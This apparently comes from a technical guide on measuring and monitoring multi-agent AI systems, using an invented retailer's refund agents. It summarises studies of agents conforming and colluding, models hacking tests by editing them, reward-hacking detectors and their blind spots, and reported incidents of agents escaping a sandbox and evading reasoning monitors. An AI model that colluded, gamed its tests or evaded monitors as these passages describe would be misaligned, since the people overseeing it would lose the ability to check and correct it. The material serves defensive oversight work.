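A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme for language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations measure the size and direction of forecast errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for right and wrong decisions. However, the retailer's four agents all run on one model, so their errors may be more alike than those of three models from different companies.

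It also matters whether two agents that fail on the same request make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

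Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers. If the link with accuracy has held, today's models share more of their errors than the models studied did. Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

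Shared mistakes also affect judge models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes as correct when it would have made them too.

Adding more models and taking a vote may not improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not identify which one.

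A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n equally correlated ones are worth when averaged:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' decisions auditable, gives the corresponding design rule that an added agent is useful only to the extent that it reduces the correlation.

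To measure the correlation in its own system, the retailer needs a separate verdict from each agent on the same run. Normally, the reviewer sees the refund agent's draft before it judges. On a random sample of runs, the retailer can have the reviewer decide from the request and the order record alone, log that verdict, and only then show it the draft. Human auditors then mark which verdicts were wrong. With error rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation is

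ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two agents each have a 10% error rate, 200 audited runs should include about two in which both are wrong when their errors are independent, and about 13 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The sample is therefore large enough to reject independence, but too small to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5. A high correlation does not show that either agent influenced the other, because some requests are difficult for both.

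### When agents read each other's answers

Communication between agents can add to the correlation they already have. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a control to separate the effect of communication from the existing correlation. Three copies of the same model answered a question, read each other's answers, and could revise their own over three further rounds. In the control, the agents answered the same questions over the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. The experiment used 2,400 questions and three open-weight models.

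Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control, depending on the model. Compared with a simple vote on the agents' first answers, it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point in two models and by an uncertain amount in the third. In longer debates, three agents together were worth little more than one independent opinion.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents just after they had read the other answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22% in the control. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52% against 35%. An agent's written explanation may therefore come after the decision it seems to explain. To find out who influenced whom, the retailer should rely on its log of what each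 agent read rather than on the reasons the agent gives.

The log should include any success rate attached to a message, because a stated track record influenced all three models more than a professional title did. The satisfied-customer mark on the retailer's refund summaries is a similar cue.

Changing how agents regard each other can increase agreement without improving their answers. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the framing of relationships between debating agents. In one comparison, the rate of consensus rose from 33.8% to 76.9%, while the share of consensus answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. If both figures cover the same debates, the share of debates ending in wrong consensus rose from about 11% to 32%. Correct consensus also rose, so a team that counted only correct agreements would have seen only an improvement.

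Making the agents more random can worsen conformity instead of reducing it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that identical agents with seven to eight billion weights began to conform after minimal contact. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased conformity. Like those in the debate study, these were small models, and they received no rewards between rounds. An operator with larger models can repeat the control, in which each agent's view of the others' messages is hidden, to see whether its agents behave the same way.

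### Eight agents choosing whether to collude

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a group learning from feedback. Eight agents based on Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. After each of three rounds, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. Collusion succeeded if the number of colluders reached a threshold of two, four, six or eight.

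Each agent started with one unit of capital, which the result of each round multiplied:

| Result of the round | Colluders | Non-colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Threshold missed | × 0.8 | × 1.0 |

The researchers used two alignment training methods to discourage collusion. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while GRPO has it produce several answers and reinforces those that score best. At a threshold of four, the untrained model's collusion rate was 76.8%. DPO reduced it to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%.

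The reduction did not last at thresholds of two and four, where early successes encouraged more agents to collude and the rates climbed again over the three rounds. At six and eight, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. With a threshold of six, the untrained model's collusion rate rose only when the gain from success was four times the loss from failure.

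Han and colleagues traced one group of GRPO-trained agents with a threshold of four. Five agents colluded in the first round, well above the average of about three for this model. The agents' reasoning was cautious at first, and three noted that holding back was probably the safest choice. In the second round, agents cited the five successful colluders as a reason to join in, and seven colluded. In the third round, all eight colluded.

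Collusion needed only four agents to succeed, and every agent received the payoff if it did, whether or not that agent had colluded. The last three agents therefore could not raise their payoff by joining if the original five continued. They may have joined to make success more certain, or because the others had.

The group's usual metrics would have looked excellent. Each agent's capital rose by 73% over the three rounds (1.2³ = 1.728), and the share of agents in the majority rose from 63% to 88% and then 100%. Agreement would also have reached 100% if all eight had refused to collude, as nearly happened in groups with high thresholds, so the operator has to record what the agents agree on.

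The average collusion rate can also mislead, because it can combine groups that are heading for full collusion with groups that are giving it up. Suppose each of eight agents colludes independently with a probability of 35.7%. About 31% of groups will then reach a threshold of four colluders in the first round, and their collusion will be rewarded. In the other groups that tried it, collusion will fail. The operator should therefore plot each group separately.

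The experiment was small. The three collusion rates correspond exactly to 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, and eight agents would make 56 decisions in one round of seven game environments. The researchers also generated the training data from the same seven environments. In the prompt they published, the agents choose between "invest" and "keep money", so an untrained agent had little reason to see anything wrong with what the paper calls collusion. The results are useful evidence that agents copy behaviour they see succeed, even when it goes against their earlier training, but weaker evidence that they imitate behaviour they recognise as harmful.

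### Bargaining and role adherence

In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents with opposing roles negotiated a number over six rounds. In one scenario, business owners wanted a higher limit on night-time noise, while residents wanted a lower one. Each agent proposed a value, then scored and commented on the others' proposals. The proposals moved the agreed value, and those with higher scores counted for more. The researchers varied the split between the two sides from 1:7 to 7:1.

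An agent broke its role if its proposal moved the value in the opposite direction from the one its role required, or left it unchanged. Lopsided groups had more violations than balanced ones, and agents in the minority were particularly likely to break their role.

The feedback helps explain this. After each round, agent i received

mᵢ = (v_new − v_old) / (vᵢ − v_old)

where vᵢ is its proposal and v_old and v_new are the values before and after the round. The researchers limited the result to between −1 and 1. Suppose the noise limit is 60 decibels, a resident's agent proposes 50, and the group moves to 64. The agent gets 4 / −10 = −0.4. If it had proposed 65 and the group had still moved to 64, it would have got 4 / 5 = 0.8. The feedback pays an agent for siding with the majority, even when its job is to oppose it.

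Violations rose over the six rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B. Agents based on GPT models often kept to their roles at first, then broke them more often from about the third round. A DPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B kept violations consistently low when tested on scenarios outside its training set. The bargaining results therefore don't support a general claim that alignment training wears off, although the collusion results might suggest one. A violation also isn't always a failure, since a negotiator may have good reason to accept a compromise.

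Among the retailer's agents, role adherence matters most for the reviewer, whose job is to stop bad decisions. The next table adds invented details to the refund example. The reviewer accepts every correct refusal, and the final decisions on the 300 ineligible requests are the same as before.

| | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds the refund agent proposed | 50 | 110 |
| Improper refunds the reviewer stopped | 30 | 10 |
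| Improper refunds paid | 20 | 100 |
| Share of improper refunds the reviewer caught | 60% | 9% |
| Agreement between the two agents | 90% | 97% |

If the reviewer had still caught 60% of improper refunds in the twelfth week, the retailer would have paid 44 of them instead of 100. The reviewer's decline accounts for 56 of the 80 additional improper refunds, so a team that examined only the refund agent would miss most of the increase.

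To calculate the catch rate, the retailer must log the refund agent's draft and the reviewer's verdict as separate events. A trace that keeps only the final reply doesn't show what the reviewer contributed. The definition of the reviewer's role also matters, because a reviewer that approves everything would still get a perfect score on a measure of whether agents keep to their own kind of task, since it spends all its time reviewing.

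### Counting adopters and tracing who copied whom

For each worrying behaviour, the retailer can calculate the share of agents that show it in each period. The denominator should include only agents that had the opportunity to show it. An agent that handled no late returns this week had no chance to refund one improperly, so counting it would make the habit look less common than it is.

An average can hide how violations are distributed. Suppose two systems of eight agents are each run 100 times. In the first, all eight agents break their role in five runs, and in the second, a single agent does so in 40 runs. Both systems have 40 violations, or 0.4 per run. The share of runs with at least one violation is 5% in the first and 40% in the second, but only the first has runs in which no agent was left to object. Han and colleagues therefore report three figures for their bargaining groups: the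 share of scenarios with any violation, the average number of violating agents per round, and the highest number in any round of a scenario, averaged over scenarios.

The retailer next traces which agents adopted the behaviour after seeing it in others. For each agent, it records when the behaviour first appeared and which messages or memory entries showing it the agent had read by then. It then compares how often agents act that way with and without such exposure.

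The order in which agents pick up a new habit is, by itself, weak evidence that one copied another. If the supplier changes the underlying model on a Monday, the refund agent may show a new habit on Tuesday and the billing agent on Thursday because refund requests are more frequent. The billing agent would seem to have copied the refund agent even if it had never read the refund agent's messages. Comparing runs where it read those messages with runs where it didn't helps, but the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

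In an invented example, the billing agent answers 2,000 questions about charges in a week. It reads summaries from the refund agent before answering 500 of them. It offers an unrequested refund in 40 of those 500 answers (8%), but in only 30 of the other 1,500 (2%). The summaries may be causing the extra offers, or they may appear more often when customers are already angry.

The retailer can rerun the 500 requests without the summaries, a control like the one in the debate study. If the billing agent then offers 15 refunds (3%) instead of 40, about 25 of the original offers depended on the summaries, and the remaining difference between 3% and 2% probably reflects the kind of customer. Because answers vary from run to run, the retailer should also repeat the 500 requests with the summaries in place to check that the number of offers stays near 40.

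### Comparing the group's outcome with a benchmark

Sometimes every agent follows its rules and stays within its role, and the harm shows only in the group's results. Pricing algorithms are the best-studied case. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated markets in which each firm's program set its own price and learned from its profits. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every result. They could see earlier prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

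The researchers measured the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 200 and the firms earn 180 on average, Δ is 0.8. In simulations with two firms, Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across all the learning settings the researchers tried. The programs had learned to punish a price cut for a time and then return gradually to high prices. A firm looking only at its own records would have seen a program that earned good profits.

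Calvano and colleagues note that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs can also price too high when they fail to learn what is best for them. They therefore tested programs that gave little weight to future profits and so had little to lose from being punished later. The index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Most of the remaining 0.16 may come from limiting the programs to 15 prices, since the gaps between those prices could alone produce an index of nearly 0.12.

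These programs were much simpler than language models and needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to settle on a strategy, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the field evidence, from German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

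The researchers didn't know which stations used the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. Adopters may differ from other stations, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to separate the effect of the software from those differences.

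Clark and Ershov estimated that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated rises of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it, so we can be more confident that margins rose than about how much. The stations that adopted the software also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, which resembles the punishment in the simulations. However, Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved, and could not tell whether competing stations used the same software.

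A manager who tested the software at one station in a three-station town would have found no effect on margins, but the same test would have given a different result once the other two stations had adopted it. For the same reason, testing agents one at a time before release can't show how a group of them will behave, and the telemetry has to record which other agents were active.

The retailer can build a similar index for refunds, with strict adherence to policy at 0 and a refund for everyone who asks at 1:

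(refunds paid − refunds due) / (refund requests − refunds due)

In the refund example, the index rises from 20 / 300 = 0.07 in the first week to 100 / 300 = 0.33 in the twelfth, a third of the way towards paying everyone. The retailer should also count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because the index would be 0 if the agents refused 100 eligible customers and paid 100 ineligible ones.

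### Channels that nobody records

All these measures depend on the retailer knowing how its agents can affect each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that a company can be badly wrong about this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared service for installing software packages, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Even the data METR received lacked a small fraction of the communication.

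This shows that a service can become a channel even though nobody built it for messages. It happened during an evaluation, not in a deployed system that was learning from feedback, so it does not show how often agents in ordinary use find such channels. The retailer's agents might leave text for each other in order notes, a shared folder of drafts or the comments on a support ticket, and a log of official handoffs would miss all of these.

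The retailer should therefore add these places to its list of feedback loops and collect access logs from them as well as from the agents. Each agent needs its own account. If all four share one, the access log will show that a note was written and read, but not by which agents. The retailer can also test for gaps by placing a harmless, unique phrase in material that only one agent can read, then searching the other agents' inputs and outputs for it.

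If the billing agent develops the same habit as the refund agent without having read anything that shows it, and no common cause explains the match, the retailer should look for a channel missing from its list.

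## Reading the agents' reasoning and internal states

The retailer's log shows which precedents the refund agent read and what it paid, but not how it decided what to pay. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may mention the policy, a precedent or the customer's likely rating. As a model produces each token, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far and determine what comes next. The written reasoning and the activations can both contain signs of a problem that don't appear in the finished reply, but they are harder to obtain and interpret than a list of actions.

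### A judge that reads the reasoning

To monitor the agents' reasoning, an operator saves the text, splits it into sentences, and gives a judge model each sentence with the passage around it. The judge flags sentences that show the behaviour in question, such as a plan to pay despite the policy. The operator then counts the flagged sentences in each run.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used such labels for 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on programming tasks. The tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass them only by hacking, which it did in 42 runs. The judge had an F1 score of 0.784 when measured against human labels. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that were correct, with recall, the share of the sentences it should have flagged that it did flag. If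 the two were equal, each would be about 78%.

Small error rates matter because the runs are long. The 42 hacked runs contain 103,681 segments of roughly sentence length, or about 2,500 per run. If a judge wrongly flagged one segment in 1,000, an average run would have two or three false flags. The retailer should therefore not raise an alarm over a single flagged segment. It can require several flags, or a flag followed by a matching action.

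The labels also have to distinguish considering a hack from deciding on one. Meek and colleagues found that some sentences marked as hacking only discussed a hack, which the model sometimes went on to reject. For one part of their work, they had a judge recheck the marked sentences and kept only those in which the model committed to the hack. The refund agent may likewise write that a refund would please the customer and then refuse it.

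To find drift, it is more useful to track how often a kind of reasoning appears over many runs than to judge a single run. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning on late returns cites earlier customers' satisfaction in 4% of runs in week 1 and 30% in week 12. The retailer can plot this rate on a control chart, and the rise suggests the shared memory as a possible cause. The rise isn't proof, because many agents in Batra and colleagues' debates had settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning, so the retailer would still need to rerun the requests without the precedents.

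### A judge that reads the actions

An action judge evaluates a run without the agents' reasoning. The operator gives it the run's tool calls, their results and the messages between agents, in order, along with the task, the policy and any records from sources other than the agents. The judge then decides whether the sequence as a whole breaks a rule or serves a purpose other than the task, and identifies the step where this happens.

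The judge needs the whole sequence because each step can look harmless on its own. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100, and the refund agent pays a customer £40 three times for the same order. A judge that sees one payment at a time can't tell that the total exceeds the limit. Similarly, it can't tell that a refund for a late return is wrong without the purchase date, which appears several steps earlier.

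This method tests what matters most to the retailer, and it works even if the agent writes no reasoning. But it doesn't show whether the refund agent misread the date or followed a precedent, and these need different fixes. It can also stop a payment only if the system holds the payment until the judge has finished.

### A linear probe

A linear probe looks for a direction in the activations that separates hacking from honest examples. In a model such as Qwen3-8B, each of 36 layers produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so a token's activation at one layer is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The simplest probe takes the average activation of the hacking examples, μ_hack, subtracts the average of the honest ones, μ_honest, and scales the result to length 1:

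u = (μ_hack − μ_honest) / ‖μ_hack − μ_honest‖

The score of a new activation h is the dot product u · h, which measures how far h lies along that direction. The toy example below uses two dimensions instead of 4,096.

| Example | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Hacking | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| Honest | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Honest | (3, 3) | 4.2 |

The hacking average is (5, 6) and the honest average is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The first score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The average scores are 7.8 for hacking and 2.8 for honest examples, and a threshold halfway between them is 5.3. A new token with activation (5, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, so the probe flags it. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, some direction will separate the two groups by chance, so the operator has to test the probe on runs not used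 to build it.

Meek and colleagues refined this method because sentences in which the model hacks and sentences in which it declines to hack both tend to come when it has finished deliberating and is about to act. A probe that contrasts hacking with all other reasoning partly detects this moment instead of the hack. The researchers therefore computed one direction for hacking and one for declining, each relative to the rest of the same run, scaled both to length 1 and subtracted the second from the first to remove what they share. For the same reason, the retailer should compare the reasoning before improper refunds with the reasoning before correct refusals.

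They also found that the highest score in a stretch of reasoning predicted a coming hack better than the average score did. For example, if four tokens score 1, 2, 9 and 2, the average of 3.5 is below the toy threshold, but the peak of 9 is well above it. Longer texts are more likely to contain a high peak, so the retailer should set the threshold using honest runs of similar length.

The probe came from only 24 runs, five of which had no hacking sentences. The researchers plot its detection scores but give no false-positive rate, so an operator can't work out how many false alarms to expect. Most of the paper is about changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers limited how far activations could move along the direction, the hacking rate fell from 27% to 3% in 60 attempts, while the model solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. This is good evidence that the direction is related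 to hacking. On tasks outside programming, they had to choose new thresholds for their interventions because the activations were distributed differently, and the retailer would have to do the same.

### Detecting shortcuts while a model writes code

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates that Meek and colleagues do not. It covers 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three attempts at a programming problem. In some runs, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution. It was told to pass the tests by any means necessary, and it took a shortcut in about a fifth of the runs. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, and a human auditor agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

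The label counted any attempted shortcut, whether or not it worked. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained with this label reached an AUC of 0.96 or more. AUC here is the chance that a run with a shortcut scores higher than a run without one on the same problem, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained to count only successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, because their training data labeled failed attempts as honest. The gap was smaller in most other settings.

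The retailer could easily make this mistake. In the first week, its refund agent proposed 50 improper refunds and the reviewer stopped 30. A detector trained only on the 20 that were paid would learn to treat the 30 that were stopped as good behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues' main detector scores each token from the activations of two layers and averages the eight highest scores, so it also relies on peaks. They combined it with other activation scores and with simple features of the finished files, such as how many test cases the model had removed. They compared this combination with "self-report" probes, which run the model again on the question "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answer "Yes", and read the activations at that point. They also compared it with a prompted judge, a copy of Qwen3-8B that read the problem, the original tests and the final files. The table shows how many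 shortcuts each method caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs.

| Detector | Extra tokens per run | Extra time | Shortcuts caught, all problems | Where tests were editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and file features | 0 | 8 ms | 99% | 98% |
| Activations alone | 0 | 3 ms | 92% | 71% |
| Self-report probes | 369–459 | 31–33 ms | 91–93% | 74–78% |
| File features alone | 0 | 1 ms | 75% | 93% |
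| Prompted judge | 1,140 | 36 ms | 68% | 6% |

Where the model could edit the tests, a simple file comparison caught more shortcuts than the activations did. File features were also the best detector when the researchers repeated this part with Llama-3.1-8B. If a rule can check the output directly, as with the retailer's purchase dates, the operator should write that rule before building a probe. The prompted judge's poor result shows that a small model can make a weak judge, but it is little evidence of how a stronger one would do.

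The activation detector can also give a score before the model finishes. Its AUC was 0.83 a quarter of the way through the final attempt, 0.92 at the halfway point and 0.99 at the end. Jiang and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the detector detects a shortcut before it begins.

The researchers removed their permissive instructions and kept the old threshold to test whether the detector depended on those instructions. Where the tests were locked, the model now took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs. The activation detector caught 73% of those runs and flagged 0.1% of honest ones. Where the tests were editable, the model took shortcuts as often as before, and the detector caught 82% of those runs but flagged 3% of honest ones instead of 1%. In 10,000 honest runs, that would mean 300 false alarms instead of 100. The number of true alarms depends on how often the model takes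 shortcuts.

Detectors did less well on kinds of shortcuts they had not been trained on. When the main detector was trained only on runs with editable tests, where nearly all shortcuts were test edits, it scored an AUC of 0.96 on hard-coded answers and similar tricks, compared with 0.997 when it was trained on both kinds of shortcuts. Another version that used the same activations fell from 0.997 to 0.67.

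Jiang and colleagues then trained the model further, subtracting the detector's score from its reward. After this training, 1.5% of passing solutions used a shortcut, compared with 85% after training without the penalty. The detector stayed fixed while the model changed, and its AUC on the model's solutions was 0.95 in steps 61 to 120, 0.89 up to step 240 and 0.98 up to step 360. These figures are imprecise because few shortcuts remained, only 36 in the first period. Despite these high AUCs, a monitor used as a training signal can stop being informative, so an operator should keep at least one monitor out of the feedback loop.

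Both papers concern programming tasks in which the model had an obvious reason to cheat, and neither includes tests on deployed agents. An improper refund that follows a stored precedent may be different, because the refund agent handles it as an ordinary case that resembles earlier ones. A probe built from examples of deliberate shortcuts may therefore never detect it.

### What access each method needs

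| Method | What the operator needs | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The full reasoning text | The supplier may provide only a summary, or nothing |
| Action judge | Tool calls, results, messages and independent records | Available for every tool that the operator runs itself |
| Linear probe | Activations at chosen layers, and labelled examples | Usually unavailable, unless the supplier runs the probe |

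If the retailer reaches its model through a supplier's interface, it can use the action judge at once. It can also run a judge on summaries of the reasoning, but a summary may leave out the sentence that would have revealed a problem. A change in how the supplier writes summaries can also look like a change in the agent. The retailer should label the summaries as such in its log and not compare them with full reasoning from another model.

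An operator that runs an open-weight model can read its activations but should not store them all. Jiang and colleagues' detector holds 9.8 megabytes of activations for a 600-token attempt, so 10,000 attempts would fill 98 gigabytes. The operator need only keep the probe's highest scores for each run, their positions in the text and the probe's version. A direction found in one model is specific to that model, so the operator has to rebuild and retest the probe when it changes models.

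### How far to rely on written reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before any harm occurs, in words an auditor can check. For some time, evidence also suggested that models had little control over their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and most of the other models tested stayed below 10%. OpenAI called the result encouraging. Its researchers had also contributed to a 2025 paper that described reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

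This changed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

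OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from evaluations in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. In its broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and it concludes that auditors need methods that examine more than the model's reasoning.

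OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but it had little to gain from reporting a decline. The results apply only indirectly to the retailer, because nobody tells the refund agent to evade a monitor. A model that can alter its reasoning also isn't necessarily deceptive. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that, in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

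A more ordinary problem is that models may write down less of their reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI attributes the decline in written reasoning to rising capability, model design, training methods and the wish to save computing costs. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. An operator that switches to a faster setting may therefore lose part of its telemetry without noticing. In tests of Astra described by Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no written reasoning.

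The retailer should therefore record how long the reasoning is in every run and what share of runs have none, and compare both with its baseline. If the reasoning shows a plan to break the policy, the retailer has strong grounds to investigate, but reasoning that shows nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the agents are following the policy. The fixed monitor in the CHERRL test, for example, read the model's reasoning and still missed three of six hacked runs.

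### Using the methods together

OpenAI combines all three methods in a system it described in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen the traffic first and are set to miss little, even if that means more false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the recent reasoning and tool use in the traffic the probes flag. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the available transcripts and reconstructs the order of events. Some of the most sensitive work, including frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

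OpenAI replayed the July incident at Hugging Face through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point at which they broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. In September, monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access during training within 15 minutes. Both results show that the system can detect serious breaches quickly, but a replay of a known incident can't show how many false alarms it raises, and neither case involved a slow change in behaviour.

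The system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes. The retailer can do the same without access to activations. It can check every refund against the order date, then send an action judge the suspicious runs and a random 5% of the rest. If 1,400 of the week's 1,500 refund runs pass the first check, the sample contains 70 of them. Two confirmed problems among the 70 would suggest about 40 among all 1,400. An estimate based on two cases is rough, but without the sample the retailer would have no estimate of how many problems its first check misses.

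## Building a dashboard that does not hide the problem

The retailer now has a dozen or more measures, from the average rating to the reviewer's catch rate, and has to decide which to show managers on one screen every Monday. Most of these numbers summarise thousands of runs, so a serious change can disappear in the summary even when every record behind it is correct.

### Easy and hard tasks

Han and colleagues, whose groups of agents learned to collude, also tested a single agent that got worse at hard problems but not at easy ones. For each mathematics problem, the agent, based on Qwen3-4B, chose either to write code, which reduced its reward by 0.7 units, or to reason without code, which reduced it by 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 units before this deduction. The researchers had picked easy problems that the model reliably solved, so skipping the code left it with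 1.0 units instead of 0.5. The agent read a summary of its past choices and rewards before each new problem, and its weights never changed.

After up to five rounds of this, the agent attempted 157 complex problems. The table shows the results for the GRPO version, which had earned extra reward for using code during training.

| Rounds of simple problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
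| Used code on complex problems | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Solved complex problems | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

Han and colleagues report that performance on simple problems was largely unaffected, but they give no figures for it.

The evidence for the fall in tool use is stronger than the evidence for the fall in accuracy. Tool use fell in every round, by about eight standard errors in total. Accuracy fluctuated as it fell from 93 correct answers to 71, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. The fall in tool use does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. In the version without alignment training, code use also fell by nearly half, from 45.2% to 24.8%, but accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%.

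The rewards are also unclear. In the main text, a correct answer to a complex problem earns 5.0 units, so using code raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. In the sample prompt, the reward for such a problem is only 1.2 units, which raises that threshold to 42 points. If the agent was trained with the sample prompt's reward, giving up the tool may have been the best way to earn a high score.

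Now suppose a service uses this agent, 90% of its traffic is simple, and the agent solves 95% of simple tasks. Both figures are assumptions. Overall success before and after the change is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 59.2% = 91.4%

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45.2% = 90.0%

When complex tasks make up 10% of traffic, a 14-point drop on them lowers the overall figure on the dashboard by only 1.4 points, to 90.0%. With 10,000 runs in each period, this drop is 3.4 standard errors, so a control chart could detect it, but few managers would worry about 90.0%. The same drop would also occur if the agent had not changed and complex tasks had grown from 10% to 14% of traffic.

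Plotting the two kinds of task separately fixes this. Among the 1,000 complex runs alone, the drop is 6.3 standard errors, nearly twice the figure for all runs combined, even though they are only a tenth of the data. Code use is also worth plotting on its own line, because it had fallen by more than 40% after two rounds, when accuracy was down by less than four points.

Teams must sort tasks by something that was fixed before the run began. If a team defined complex tasks as those in which the agent wrote code, every hard task that the agent tried without code would count as simple, and the complex group would shrink as the agent skipped code more often. The retailer can sort refund requests by days since purchase.

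### A changing mix of requests

The total can even rise while results get worse on every kind of task. The following figures are invented.

| | Share of traffic, before | Success, before | Share of traffic, after | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 80% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Complex tasks | 20% | 59% | 8% | 45% |
| All tasks | 100% | 87.8% | 100% | 90.1% |

The agent does worse on both kinds of task, but its overall results improve because it now receives far more of the kind it is good at. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

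To separate the two effects, let w be a group's share of traffic and s its success rate, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later. The change in the total is

Σ w₀(s₁ − s₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)s₁

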